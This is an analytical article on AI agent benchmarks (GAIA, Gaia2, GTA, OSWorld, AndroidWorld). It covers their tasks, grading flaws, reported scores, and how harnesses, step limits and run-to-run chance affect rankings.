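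Agents also fail for reasons other than limited search tools. *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* (Sashank, 2025) examines Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from Hugging Face, which failed about 40% of the text-only Level 1 questions it was given. Annotators reviewed the failed attempts step by step and found that the most common problem was a skipped action, such as not scrolling down a page that contained the answer. Faulty logic and invented information were also common. These are failures of persistence and care, which Mialon and colleagues wanted to test.

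The annotators in that study usually agreed on the exact step after which an attempt could no longer succeed. GAIA's scorer doesn't use this information, because it checks only the final answer. Developers may also submit a record of the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't affect the score.

The same limitation applies to successes. Mialon and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 without web access could answer some questions for which the annotators had needed a browser, mostly because the facts were in its training data. Such answers can be out of date and have no source to check.

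The scorer also doesn't reward agents for admitting uncertainty. When GPT-4 answered "Unable to provide" to the question about the specimens, it got zero, the same score as for naming the wrong city. Guessing can only help, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to make the agent answer every time. In legal or medical research, a confident wrong answer can do much more harm than no answer, and two agents with the same GAIA score may differ greatly in how often they give confident wrong answers.

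Questions with short answers also leave out other parts of research work. A person who asks an assistant to compare suppliers or summarise a dispute wants a few pages, with sources and some indication of which claims are doubtful. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask vaguer questions than theirs, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one, but they left this out because it is hard to grade. All the questions are also in English, and many depend on English-language web pages, so a high score is little evidence of how well an agent can do research in Hindi or Arabic.

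GAIA's questions don't require an agent to change anything outside its own workspace, for example by uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. Hugging Face, which helped to create GAIA, calls it "read-only" in *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), its announcement of a successor. Gaia2 has 1,000 new scenarios set in a simulated phone, where an agent might have to update contacts, reschedule an appointment after a reply arrives, or order a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes. Some requests are ambiguous, and some tools are designed to fail.

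When Hugging Face tested leading models on Gaia2 in September 2025, the best ones had nearly solved the search tasks and the simple instructions. All of them still struggled with ambiguous requests, changing circumstances and unreliable tools, and did worst on tasks that depended on timing. Those models are now more than a year old, so the gaps have probably narrowed. But the results show that an agent can be very good at finding answers, which is most of what GAIA tests, and still be unreliable when acting on someone's behalf.

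## GTA's image-based tasks and its measures of tool use

GAIA leaves the choice of tools to each developer, but GTA (General Tool Agents) comes with 14 working tools. Wang and colleagues also recorded the correct tool calls for each task, which lets them measure where an agent goes wrong. GTA is unrelated to *GTA1*, a model that clicks on things in graphical interfaces, and to a generator of web tasks also called GTA.

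### Queries that do not name their tools

The benchmark has 229 human-written queries and 252 images. Each query comes with one or two images, such as a photo, a menu, a screenshot or a handwritten equation. One user wants to know how many days a bottle of fish oil will last a family of five. Another wants the highest-rated restaurant circled on a map.

| Category | Tools |
|---|---|
| Perception | Read text in an image, describe an image, describe one part of it, locate an object |
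| Operation | Draw a box, add text, search Google |
| Logic | Calculate, solve equations, plot a chart, read mathematical formulas, count objects |
| Creativity | Generate an image from text, change an image's style |

Most queries need two or three of these tools, and the reference solutions average 2.4 tool calls. Models that can't take images as input, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, depend on the perception tools for all their information about a picture.

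GTA's annotators had to avoid wording that gave away the right tool. They could not write "Please detect the orange", for example, because this points to the tool that locates objects. Some earlier benchmarks spelled out the steps. A query in one asks for an illustration, then a list of the objects in it, then labels on those objects. An agent can complete that task by following the instructions, whereas a GTA agent has to plan the steps itself. GTA's approach is more realistic, since people rarely tell an assistant which tool to use.

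The queries are less varied than their number suggests. The researchers wrote 15 examples, and the annotators made new queries from each one by changing the scenario or swapping, adding or removing a tool. An agent that has trouble with one example may therefore fail many of the queries based on it.

### One query from photo to answer

In one of the paper's examples, a 23-year-old woman shows a photo of a fruit. She asks how many grams of it she needs to meet the recommended US vitamin C intake for 2021, and suggests looking at Wikipedia and the National Institutes of Health. The solution has four steps:

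1. The image description tool identifies the fruit as an orange.
2. A Google search finds Wikipedia's figure for oranges, 53 mg of vitamin C per 100 g.
3. Another search finds the recommended intake for women, 75 mg.
4. The calculator works out 75 ÷ 53 × 100 = 141.5, which rounds to 142.

Three annotators with computer science backgrounds ran the tools by hand to produce a reference chain like this for every query. They recorded the name of each tool, its arguments (inputs such as search terms) and its result. If a tool misread the image, they discarded the query.

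The researchers gave the annotators a GPT-4-generated chain for each query to show them the right format. If the annotators kept parts of these drafts, GPT-4 may have had a small advantage in the tests that compare a model's steps with the reference.

### Two modes and five measures

In step-by-step mode, the model receives the query and the correct earlier steps and predicts the next one, without any tools being run. A model predicting the fourth step of the vitamin C task already knows that the fruit is an orange and has both figures, so earlier errors can't cause a mistake in the calculation. In end-to-end mode, the model runs the tools itself and continues from its own earlier steps, including any errors. If it mistakes the orange for a grapefruit, it will probably search for the wrong number and get the wrong answer.

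| Measure | Mode | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| InstAcc | Step by step | How often the model produces a step without errors, including errors of format |
| ToolAcc | Step by step | How often it chooses the reference tool |
| ArgAcc | Step by step | How often it gives the tool the right arguments |
| SummAcc | Step by step | How accurately it states the final answer after seeing all the correct tool results |
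| AnsAcc | End to end | How accurate its final answer is when it runs the tools itself |

Wang and colleagues define ArgAcc using only the names of the arguments, but they also discuss it as a test of whether the arguments' values and format are correct.

In end-to-end mode, GTA also compares the tools the agent used with the reference set. For each category of tools, it calculates an F1 score, which falls if the agent leaves out necessary tools or uses unnecessary ones.

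The step-by-step measures can mark down a valid plan that differs from the reference. In the vitamin C task, the agent can look up either oranges or the recommended intake first. If it starts with the recommended intake, it chooses the correct tool, Google search, but its search terms differ from the reference, so it could lose a mark on ArgAcc. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that many GTA queries have several valid tool chains, although the benchmark records only one. AnsAcc avoids this problem for text answers because it scores only the answer, not the steps that led to it.

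### How the answers are scored

AnsAcc covers the 172 queries with text answers (156 objective and 16 subjective). A second version also covers the 57 queries that ask for an image.

For objective queries, an answer passes if it contains every phrase on a required list and none on a forbidden list. This is less strict than GAIA's exact match, since "142 grams" is accepted as well as "142".

A wrong answer could also pass. In another GTA task, the user shows a recipe and a photo of some eggs and asks how many boxes are needed for twelve servings. The gold answer is 2. The reply "Each serving needs 2 eggs, so buy 5 boxes" would pass because it contains the required number, unless 5 was on the forbidden list. The correct reply "two boxes" could fail if the list of accepted answers included only the digit.

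Forbidden phrases help catch agents that mention every possible answer, but they can also cause correct answers to fail. In one task, the user wants two graphics cards that together meet a speed target without using too much power, and the correct choice is a 40HX and a 90HX. If the other cards are on the forbidden list, an agent that names the right pair but also explains why it rejected another card will fail.

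For subjective queries, the grader measures how similar the answer is to three reference answers from different annotators. A small language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If **p** is the embedding of the agent's answer and **r** that of a reference answer, the score is

*s* = max(cos(**p**, **r**), 0)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The grader keeps the highest of the three scores, so the agent gets a mark between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

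One subjective query shows a warning sign and asks what to avoid and why. A reference answer is "You should avoid swimming due to the dangerous current." The reply "You needn't avoid swimming, as the current isn't dangerous" is wrong and dangerous, but it would probably score well because it uses nearly the same words as the reference. It would probably score higher than a correct reply worded differently, such as "Stay on the beach or you may be swept out to sea."

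When the user wants an image, the grader doesn't look at the image. It checks whether the agent used the right image tools and compares their arguments with the reference. The score is a product over the *n* image tools in the reference chain:

*s* = (*u*₁ × *sim*₁) × … × (*u*ₙ × *sim*ₙ)

For each tool, *u* is 1 if the agent used it and 0 if not, and *sim* is the similarity between the agent's arguments and the reference. An agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two tools scores 0.72, and one that leaves out either tool scores 0. The formula covers the tools for drawing boxes, adding text, generating images and changing their style, but not the plotting tool, so it is unclear how queries that ask for a chart are scored.

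Scoring the arguments is a poor substitute for scoring the image. On the restaurant map, the reference argument is a set of coordinates, and a box around the wrong restaurant can score highly if its coordinates look similar as text. For a query that asks for a picture of a cake with certain ingredients, an agent could lose marks for writing a longer or more imaginative description than the annotator's, even if the cake looks perfect.

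Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that these similarity scores overstate the ability of weak agents. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 3% of the objective queries correctly but scored 62% on the image queries, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 68%. Mixtral-8x7B scored 1% on the objective queries and 62% on the subjective ones. The objective queries are therefore the best guide to an agent's ability, although their grader can also make mistakes.

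### The 2024 results

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-4 had the highest AnsAcc, 46.59%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen1.5-72B, scored 13.32%. The table shows results for some of them, in percent.

| Model | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | SummAcc | AnsAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.2 | 61.4 | 37.9 | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 72.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 42.9 | 20.8 | 60.2 | 23.6 |
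| Claude 3 Opus | 64.8 | 54.4 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 23.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 48.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 68.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.6 | 36.8 | 4.3 | 69.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 3.1 |

ArgAcc was the lowest of the step-by-step measures for nearly every model, and it correlated most strongly with AnsAcc. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing arguments was the main bottleneck. They point out that GPT-4o followed instructions and chose tools better than GPT-4 but had a lower ArgAcc and gave fewer correct answers.

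But ArgAcc probably overstates the problem. If every tool call had to match the reference arguments, and GPT-4 had a 38% chance of getting each one right, it would complete only about 10% of queries with 2.4 calls. It actually scored 47%. Agents can retry failed calls in end-to-end mode, and mistakes may cluster in the same queries, but many of the arguments ArgAcc counted as wrong must still have worked well enough. For example, a search for "vitamin C in oranges" is as useful as one for "vitamin C content in oranges per 100g".

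The researchers also examined why GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B failed to produce valid arguments. The two models had almost opposite problems.

| Cause | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user for more information | 24 | 0 |
| Wrote down thoughts but took no action | 31 | 2 |
| Wrote arguments in invalid JSON, a standard data format | 5 | 118 |
| Added extra text that made the arguments unreadable | 0 | 51 |
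| Tried to call several tools at once | 1 | 43 |
| Repeated parts of the prompt | 0 | 41 |
| Gave a final answer in the wrong format | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 62 | 260 |

GPT-4 usually failed because it took no action, and Llama-3-8B usually failed because it could not follow the format. Some of these failures have little to do with planning. Calling several tools at once is often sensible, such as when an agent has two separate facts to look up, but the harness did not allow it. Asking the user for details can also be sensible, although here the images already contained what GPT-4 needed.

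AnsAcc is safer to use without the image queries, because the scores that include them are less reliable. Including them lowers Claude 3 Opus's score from 23.44% to 14.47%. But if the new score is an average over all 229 queries, as the other models' results suggest, it should be at least 17.6% even if Claude got zero on every image query. Mistral Large's combined score is also too low to be possible.

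### Scores in 2026

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues added newer models to the GTA leaderboard, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two months later, *GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models still scored below 50% on the original tasks. It calls these tasks GTA-Atomic, to distinguish them from a new set of longer tasks called GTA-Workflow.

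If this score is comparable with the AnsAcc of 2024, the best models beat GPT-4 by less than four points after almost two years. By contrast, the top GAIA score rose from 15% to 93% between 2023 and 2026. The models on the February list already have successors, which may do better on GTA.

Other researchers have reported higher scores with different harnesses. The standard GTA harness uses ReAct, a text format in which the model writes a thought, the name of one tool and its input, then waits for the result. Kim and colleagues used the same format but told agents about invalid calls and let them continue. They also added fake tools with names similar to the real ones to test whether agents could recover from choosing a tool that didn't work.

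*Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) gives scores for agents that write code to call their tools. It takes most of its comparison scores from earlier reports, so the setups may differ between models.

| Model | ReAct text format | Code-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% (Kim and colleagues) | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% (Kim and colleagues) | No score |
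| GPT-5 | No score | 60.9% |

The figures from Kim and colleagues combine objective and subjective results in the same way as AnsAcc, whereas their published overall scores also include the image queries.

These differences are large. GPT-4o gains almost 16 points, more than four times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 among the code-writing agents. However, the scores don't all cover the same queries. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024), which introduced one of the code-writing agents, reports 53.85% and 52.56% for two versions. These percentages correspond to 84 and 82 out of 156, so it seems to have counted only the objective queries. It also uses the name ToolAcc for a measure that combines tool selection with the summary of the answer. Scores with the same name can therefore measure different things in different GTA papers.

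### Why the scores are still low

The tasks look easy. Wang and colleagues did not publish a human score, but their annotators solved every query with the same tools. Scores may be low because even short tasks give an agent several chances to fail. An agent that must get three steps right and succeeds at each 80% of the time will complete only 51% of tasks.

The difficulty of GTA's tasks probably doesn't fully explain its low scores, because better models have gained so little. In the comparison of code-writing agents, GPT-5 beats GPT-4o by 26 points on GAIA but by only 4 on GTA. Different setups could account for some of this difference, but the two benchmarks require similar skills, so a large improvement on GAIA should have come with a bigger one on GTA. Something specific to GTA's tools, format or grading may be holding the scores down.

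The text format was a problem in 2024, particularly for open-weight models. Wang and colleagues tested how much it mattered by comparing Llama-2-7B with a version that other researchers had trained on the ReAct and JSON formats. The training raised InstAcc from 31% to 72%, but AnsAcc only from 4.0% to 6.5%. Even when the model wrote commands properly, it usually chose the wrong ones or misused the results.

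Newer models rarely break the format. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 named a nonexistent tool in about 0.3% of its steps and formatted the arguments wrongly in 0.4%. These figures don't include cases in which an agent stopped too early or asked the user a question, as GPT-4 often did. Claude still failed 73 of the 156 objective queries, and invalid commands can explain very few of those failures.

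A small model can also do fairly well in the original harness. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, ran seven models on 112 GTA queries with numerical answers. Qwen3.5-9B answered 40.2% correctly, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.0%. GTA scores still differ widely between models, even if the top scores haven't risen much.

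The same experiment tested whether 14 tools were too many to choose from. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.3% with no tools and 45.5% with a smaller selection suited to each type of task. The latter score was about five points, or six queries, higher than with all 14 tools. Irrelevant tools are a distraction, but the model still got more than half of the queries wrong after they were removed.

Weak tools may be a bigger problem. The annotators removed queries on which the tools failed, so each remaining query had at least one route that worked, but an agent can reasonably choose a different one. For example, it might ask the counting tool for "eggs in the box" when the annotator asked for "egg", and get a different number. In 2024, about a quarter of GPT-4's failed tool calls fell into a category made up mainly of internal tool errors. This figure is only a rough guide, because the published shares for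 GPT-4o in the same breakdown add up to 111%.

Current models can read most photos and menus without help. A harness that makes them rely on a separate image description tool can give them worse information than they would get from the image directly. The code-writing agents use models that can process images, which may be one reason they score higher. But they also use different tools and can combine several operations in one program, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helps.

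Queries that rely on web search become harder to answer as web pages change. GTA has a search tool but no browser, so an agent can see search results but can't open the pages. One sample query requires the number of Boeing 787-8s an airline owned on 31 December 2023, which the annotator found on Wikipedia. The airline's entry may now give a different number, and the agent can't open an old version. Zhang and colleagues classify 35 of GTA's numerical queries as web lookups. If search stopped working for all of them, AnsAcc would fall by at most 20 points.

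The grading must also account for some of the lost marks. Subjective answers almost never get full marks, because even correct ones are worded differently from the references. If good ones average about 0.75, this lowers the highest realistic AnsAcc by a little over two points.

SummAcc suggests a larger loss. This test gave models all the correct tool results, yet none scored above 75% in 2024. Six models, from GPT-4 to Llama-3-70B, scored between 68% and 75%, although their AnsAcc ranged from 8% to 47%. Such different models would be unlikely to have such similar top scores unless something in the queries or the scoring limited them. However, the paper gives no formula for SummAcc, so the same limit may not apply to AnsAcc.

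Some gold answers may also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to heat food in a microwave for two minutes, but the gold answer is to press "1 min" once and "10 sec" three times, which adds up to 90 seconds. Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of GTA, so it is unclear how common such mistakes are. Even if GTA had as many defective tasks as OSWorld or GAIA, they would explain only a minority of the failures.

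The choice of harness has the largest measured effect, with a gap of 11 to 16 points between harnesses. The tools and the way agents use them are therefore a better explanation for the low scores than phrase matching alone, but the grader still marks about 40% of GPT-5's answers wrong. To find out how many of these are real mistakes, researchers could give a current model direct access to the images and have people check every answer the grader rejects. With only 172 text queries, this would take a few days at most.

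## How much a score moves with chance, step limits and harness

GTA scores depend heavily on the harness, as do scores on other benchmarks. Step limits and chance also affect scores. Chance matters most when two agents have similar scores, but a different step limit or harness can reverse even a large gap.

### Luck in the choice of tasks

Chance affects a score in two ways. A different set of tasks of the same kind might have suited the agent better or worse, and the agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

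The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an agent that passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 361 OSWorld tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/361) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If an agent were tested on many different sets of 361 similar tasks, about 95% of its scores would fall within two standard errors, or roughly four points, of its true success rate.

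| Benchmark | Tasks | Example score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 361 | 80% | 2.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 80% | 3.7 points | ±7.3 points |
| GAIA (test set, rounded) | 300 | 90% | 1.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| GTA (text answers) | 172 | 45% | 3.8 points | ±7.4 points |

On GAIA, one standard error is about five questions, more than the gap between first and fifth place on the July 2026 leaderboard.

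The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which makes some benchmarks look more precise than they are. GTA's queries, for example, come in families based on 15 examples. If the 172 text queries form 15 equal groups and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 3.8 to 5.4 points.

A similar mistake is possible with AndroidWorld, where three random seeds produce 348 attempts from only 116 templates. At a score of 80%, using 348 as the sample size gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the uncertainty about other kinds of phone task is closer to 3.7 points.

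The formula also fails at the extremes. It gives a standard error of zero for Minitap's 100% on AndroidWorld, but an agent with a true success rate of 97.4% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 116 tasks.

### Is 86.0% better than 83.4%?

In Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified list, Claude Fable 5 has 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 has 83.4%. Both results come from one run with a limit of 100 steps. If the two agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

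√(0.86 × 0.14/361 + 0.834 × 0.166/361) = 0.027

The 2.6-point gap is about one standard error. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. For a gap this size to be statistically significant by this method, OSWorld would need nearly 1,500 tasks, about four times as many as it has.

But Fable 5 and Opus 5 attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is more precise. Only the tasks that one passed and the other failed help to decide which is better, and Fable 5 must have passed about nine more of these than Opus 5.

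Suppose that Fable 5 passed 10 tasks that Opus 5 failed, and Opus 5 passed 1 that Fable 5 failed. If the agents were equally good, each of these 11 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 1.2% of the time, so the result would be good evidence that Fable 5 is better. If the split were 34 to 25, the nine-task gap and the published percentages would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

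The calculation for separate task sets in effect assumes that the agents' failures are unrelated, which would mean they disagree on about 94 tasks. The real number is probably much lower, because good agents tend to have trouble with the same tasks, and defective tasks can cause all of them to fail. Xie and colleagues publish the records of verified runs on Hugging Face, so anyone can count the disagreements.

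### Running the same agent again

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one run may start with a menu and the next with a keyboard shortcut. Developers can often reduce this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but that doesn't make an agent fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it and still got different results from identical tasks. They attribute this to causes such as tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is processing.

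The model itself may also change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replaced a model's parameters without notice while keeping its name. Services that resell access to many models can supply versions of a model whose parameters are stored at different precision.

Yutori's table has a column for the standard deviation, which measures how far repeated scores typically fall from their average. Most entries show 0.0 only because they come from a single run, which isn't enough to estimate it. The table below shows some agents with more than one run, all with a limit of 100 steps.

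| Agent | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 1.5 points |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 66.0% | 1.1 points |
| OpenCUA-72B | 3 | 45.0% | 0.9 points |
| OpenCUA-7B | 3 | 26.6% | 0.4 points |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 2 | 80.4% | 2.2 points |

Most deviations across repeated runs are between 0.4 and 2.2 points. One framework's deviation is 0.2, but this is a rough estimate from only two runs, which can be close together or far apart by luck. Agent S3's ten runs with GPT-5 are the best evidence in the list.

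For that agent, the standard error formula gives 2.5 points, which already includes both sources of chance. Variation between runs, at 1.5 points, accounts for about a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.1 points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

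Repeating runs is much more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. If the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 5 each vary by 1.5 points between runs, the difference between one run of each varies by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the gap between the two agents' scores. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce that variation to 0.7 points.

Extra runs can also mislead if a developer publishes only the best one. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the agent's average, and the best of ten about 2.3 points.

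AndroidWorld scores can vary more, because the benchmark has fewer tasks and a new seed also changes the details of each task. Rawles and colleagues reported three scores for M3A, each with a different seed, and the standard deviation of those scores is 3.7 points.

Developers rarely repeat their tests, partly because of the cost. One run of Claude Opus 4 on GAIA's 165 validation questions with the HF Open Deep Research harness cost $1,686, according to Princeton University's page on the harness, so five runs would cost more than $8,000.

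### Step limits

OSWorld's maintainers tested several agents with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. The table shows their scores.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| CoACT-1 (framework) | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

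Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points higher at the highest step limit than at the lowest, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap comes from long tasks. About 12% of OSWorld tasks take a person more than 20 actions, and an agent that performs one action per step can't finish those within 15 steps. Agents also need steps to recover from mistakes.

Extra steps usually help less as the limit rises. Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points from the first 35 extra steps but only 4.8 from the next 50. OpenCUA-72B gained almost nothing beyond 50 steps, presumably because it was stuck on the tasks it had not finished by then. CoACT-1 gained less than a point when its limit rose from 100 steps to 150.

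Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with a limit of 100 steps than with a limit of 50. Extra steps could hurt an agent that keeps changing a document after finishing the task, but each score comes from a single run, and a drop of this size could easily be chance.

Changing the step limit can also reverse a ranking. With 15 steps, the September 2025 version of AutoGLM-OS-9B scored 46.9%, four points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 50 steps, it scored 48.0%, ten points less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AutoGLM-OS can run code directly, which probably helps it finish in fewer steps.

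The better limit depends on how the agent will be used. A low limit favors agents that work efficiently, which matters to someone waiting for the result, while a high limit better shows what an agent can do if left alone overnight.

The amount of work in a step also varies. One reply in OSWorld's original harness can contain several actions, and a framework may call several models before it makes a single click. Two agents with the same step limit can therefore differ greatly in time and cost.

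### Adding software on OSWorld

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself in March 2026 and 81.5% in May as part of Pointer Agent, a framework that can also run code. The 9.4-point difference is about 34 tasks, or three standard errors even without a task-by-task comparison. Edits to the tasks between March and May may account for a little of it. When Pointer's developers replaced Sonnet 4.6 with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the score rose by only a further 2.1 points.

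The choice of framework matters too. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a limit of 100 steps, four frameworks scored as follows:

| Framework with Claude Opus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent S3 (one attempt per task) | 66.0% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | 67.1% |
| HIPPO Agent | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | 76.3% |

Someone who knew only that Opus 4.5 had scored 66% would underestimate what it can do in a different framework by ten points.

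Frameworks can help even more when they make up for a specific weakness. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% in the Agent S2.5 framework. XLANG Lab points out that reasoning models could do well in such systems without special training in computer use. These systems often use one model to decide what to do and another, trained to find things on a screen, to work out where to click. Models that already click accurately have less to gain from the second model.

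Agent S3 can also make several attempts at a task and choose among them. With GPT-5, it scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it chose among ten. This 7.3-point gain is about five times the deviation between its single-attempt runs, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

Whether a user would benefit from ten attempts depends on the task. Ten attempts take roughly ten times as much computing as one, and they need a computer that can return to its starting state, as OSWorld's virtual machine can. On a real computer, ten attempts at editing a copy of a spreadsheet do no harm, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The single-attempt score is therefore the better guide for tasks that change something outside the machine.

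### The same model in two harnesses on GAIA

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team at Princeton used two harnesses for GAIA: its own HAL Generalist Agent, which works with several kinds of benchmark, and Open Deep Research. The scores below come from *GAIA Benchmark*, the Open Deep Research page and Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page. Each is from a single run on the 165 validation questions.

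| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 30.9% | +43.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | 35.8% | +28.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% | +7.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% | −27.3 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 123 GAIA questions correctly in the Generalist harness and 51 in Open Deep Research. It also cost less in the Generalist harness, $178 compared with $452. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both, so Sonnet 4.5 was 25 points ahead of it in the Generalist harness and 19 points behind it in Open Deep Research. Neither result shows which model is better at GAIA's questions.

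Some of these differences probably come from faults rather than from how well a model suits a harness. In the Generalist harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% with its reasoning mode off and 64.8% with it set to high. The same change raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only 8 points, and Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) High* page shows a small drop for Sonnet 4.5, to 70.9%. Opus 4's gain of more than 34 points is so much larger that something may have gone wrong in its run with reasoning off.

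Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes faults that the team later found and repaired in the Generalist harness. A missing software component made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet, which would have lowered its scores. But the harness also left several ways for an agent to reach the gold answers, which could have raised its scores. The 2025 scores in the table probably predate the repairs, so the Generalist harness's advantage may be smaller than it appears.

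The harness affects scores on CORE-Bench as well as on GAIA. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.3% on it in the Generalist harness and 62.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Princeton University's *HAL* site has paused updates with new models, so these comparisons don't show whether the latest models are equally sensitive to the harness.

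*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting produced an equal or lower score. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning often does harm, because at least 18 such results would be expected by chance if it had no effect. It is better evidence that the effect was often too small for single runs to detect.

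### One success or success every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts a task *k* times. Pass@*k* is the probability of at least one success, and pass^*k* is the probability that every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

For a task with *p* = 0.8, they move apart quickly:

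| Attempts (*k*) | At least one success (pass@*k*) | Success every time (pass^*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 10.7% |

These figures apply to one task and cannot be calculated from an agent's overall score, because the probability of success differs between tasks. Suppose two agents both average 80% on 100 tasks. One always passes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass@5 is almost 100% and its pass^5 is about 33%.

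Real agents fall somewhere in between. Midscene's developers reported 93.1% on AndroidWorld for first attempts and 97.4% when one success in three attempts counted as a pass. If every task had the same 93.1% chance of success, an agent given three attempts at each would almost always pass all 116. Instead, the agent failed three tasks on every attempt, which suggests that it could not do them, the graders were wrong, or both.

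Pass@*k* is useful when a person or program can reliably identify a correct attempt. For example, a programmer can test five versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass@*k* also sets an upper limit on how much a framework like Agent S3 can gain by choosing among its own attempts, because the framework can only choose a successful attempt if there is one.

The pass^*k* score is more informative when an agent does a task every day without supervision. An agent that processes refunds correctly 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting five in a row right. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

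### How consistent agents are on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on the 165 validation questions, using a repaired version of the Generalist harness. For each question *t*, they calculated the share of successful runs, *p̂ₜ*. Their measure of outcome consistency, *C*, is an average over all *T* questions:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

A question scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every question with mixed results, so the consistency scores in that version are not comparable with the final ones.

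Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, and Princeton's *Agent* page lists its accuracy as 62.8%. Over five runs, a consistency of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 must have passed some runs and failed others on about 40% to 60% of the questions. Even an agent with a consistency of 0.84 had mixed results on at least a sixth of them.

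An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. One agent in the test answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but had a consistency of 0.84, mostly because it kept failing the same questions. The highest-scoring agent, with 79.2%, had the same consistency.

The consistency scores can also be used to estimate how much a GAIA score varies between runs. Corrected for the small number of runs, the standard deviation is √(5(1 − *C*)/(16 × 165)). This gives about 1.7 points for the most consistent agents and 2.8 for the least consistent, similar to the largest deviations on OSWorld. A second run of GPT-5.5 could easily differ from the first by three or four points.

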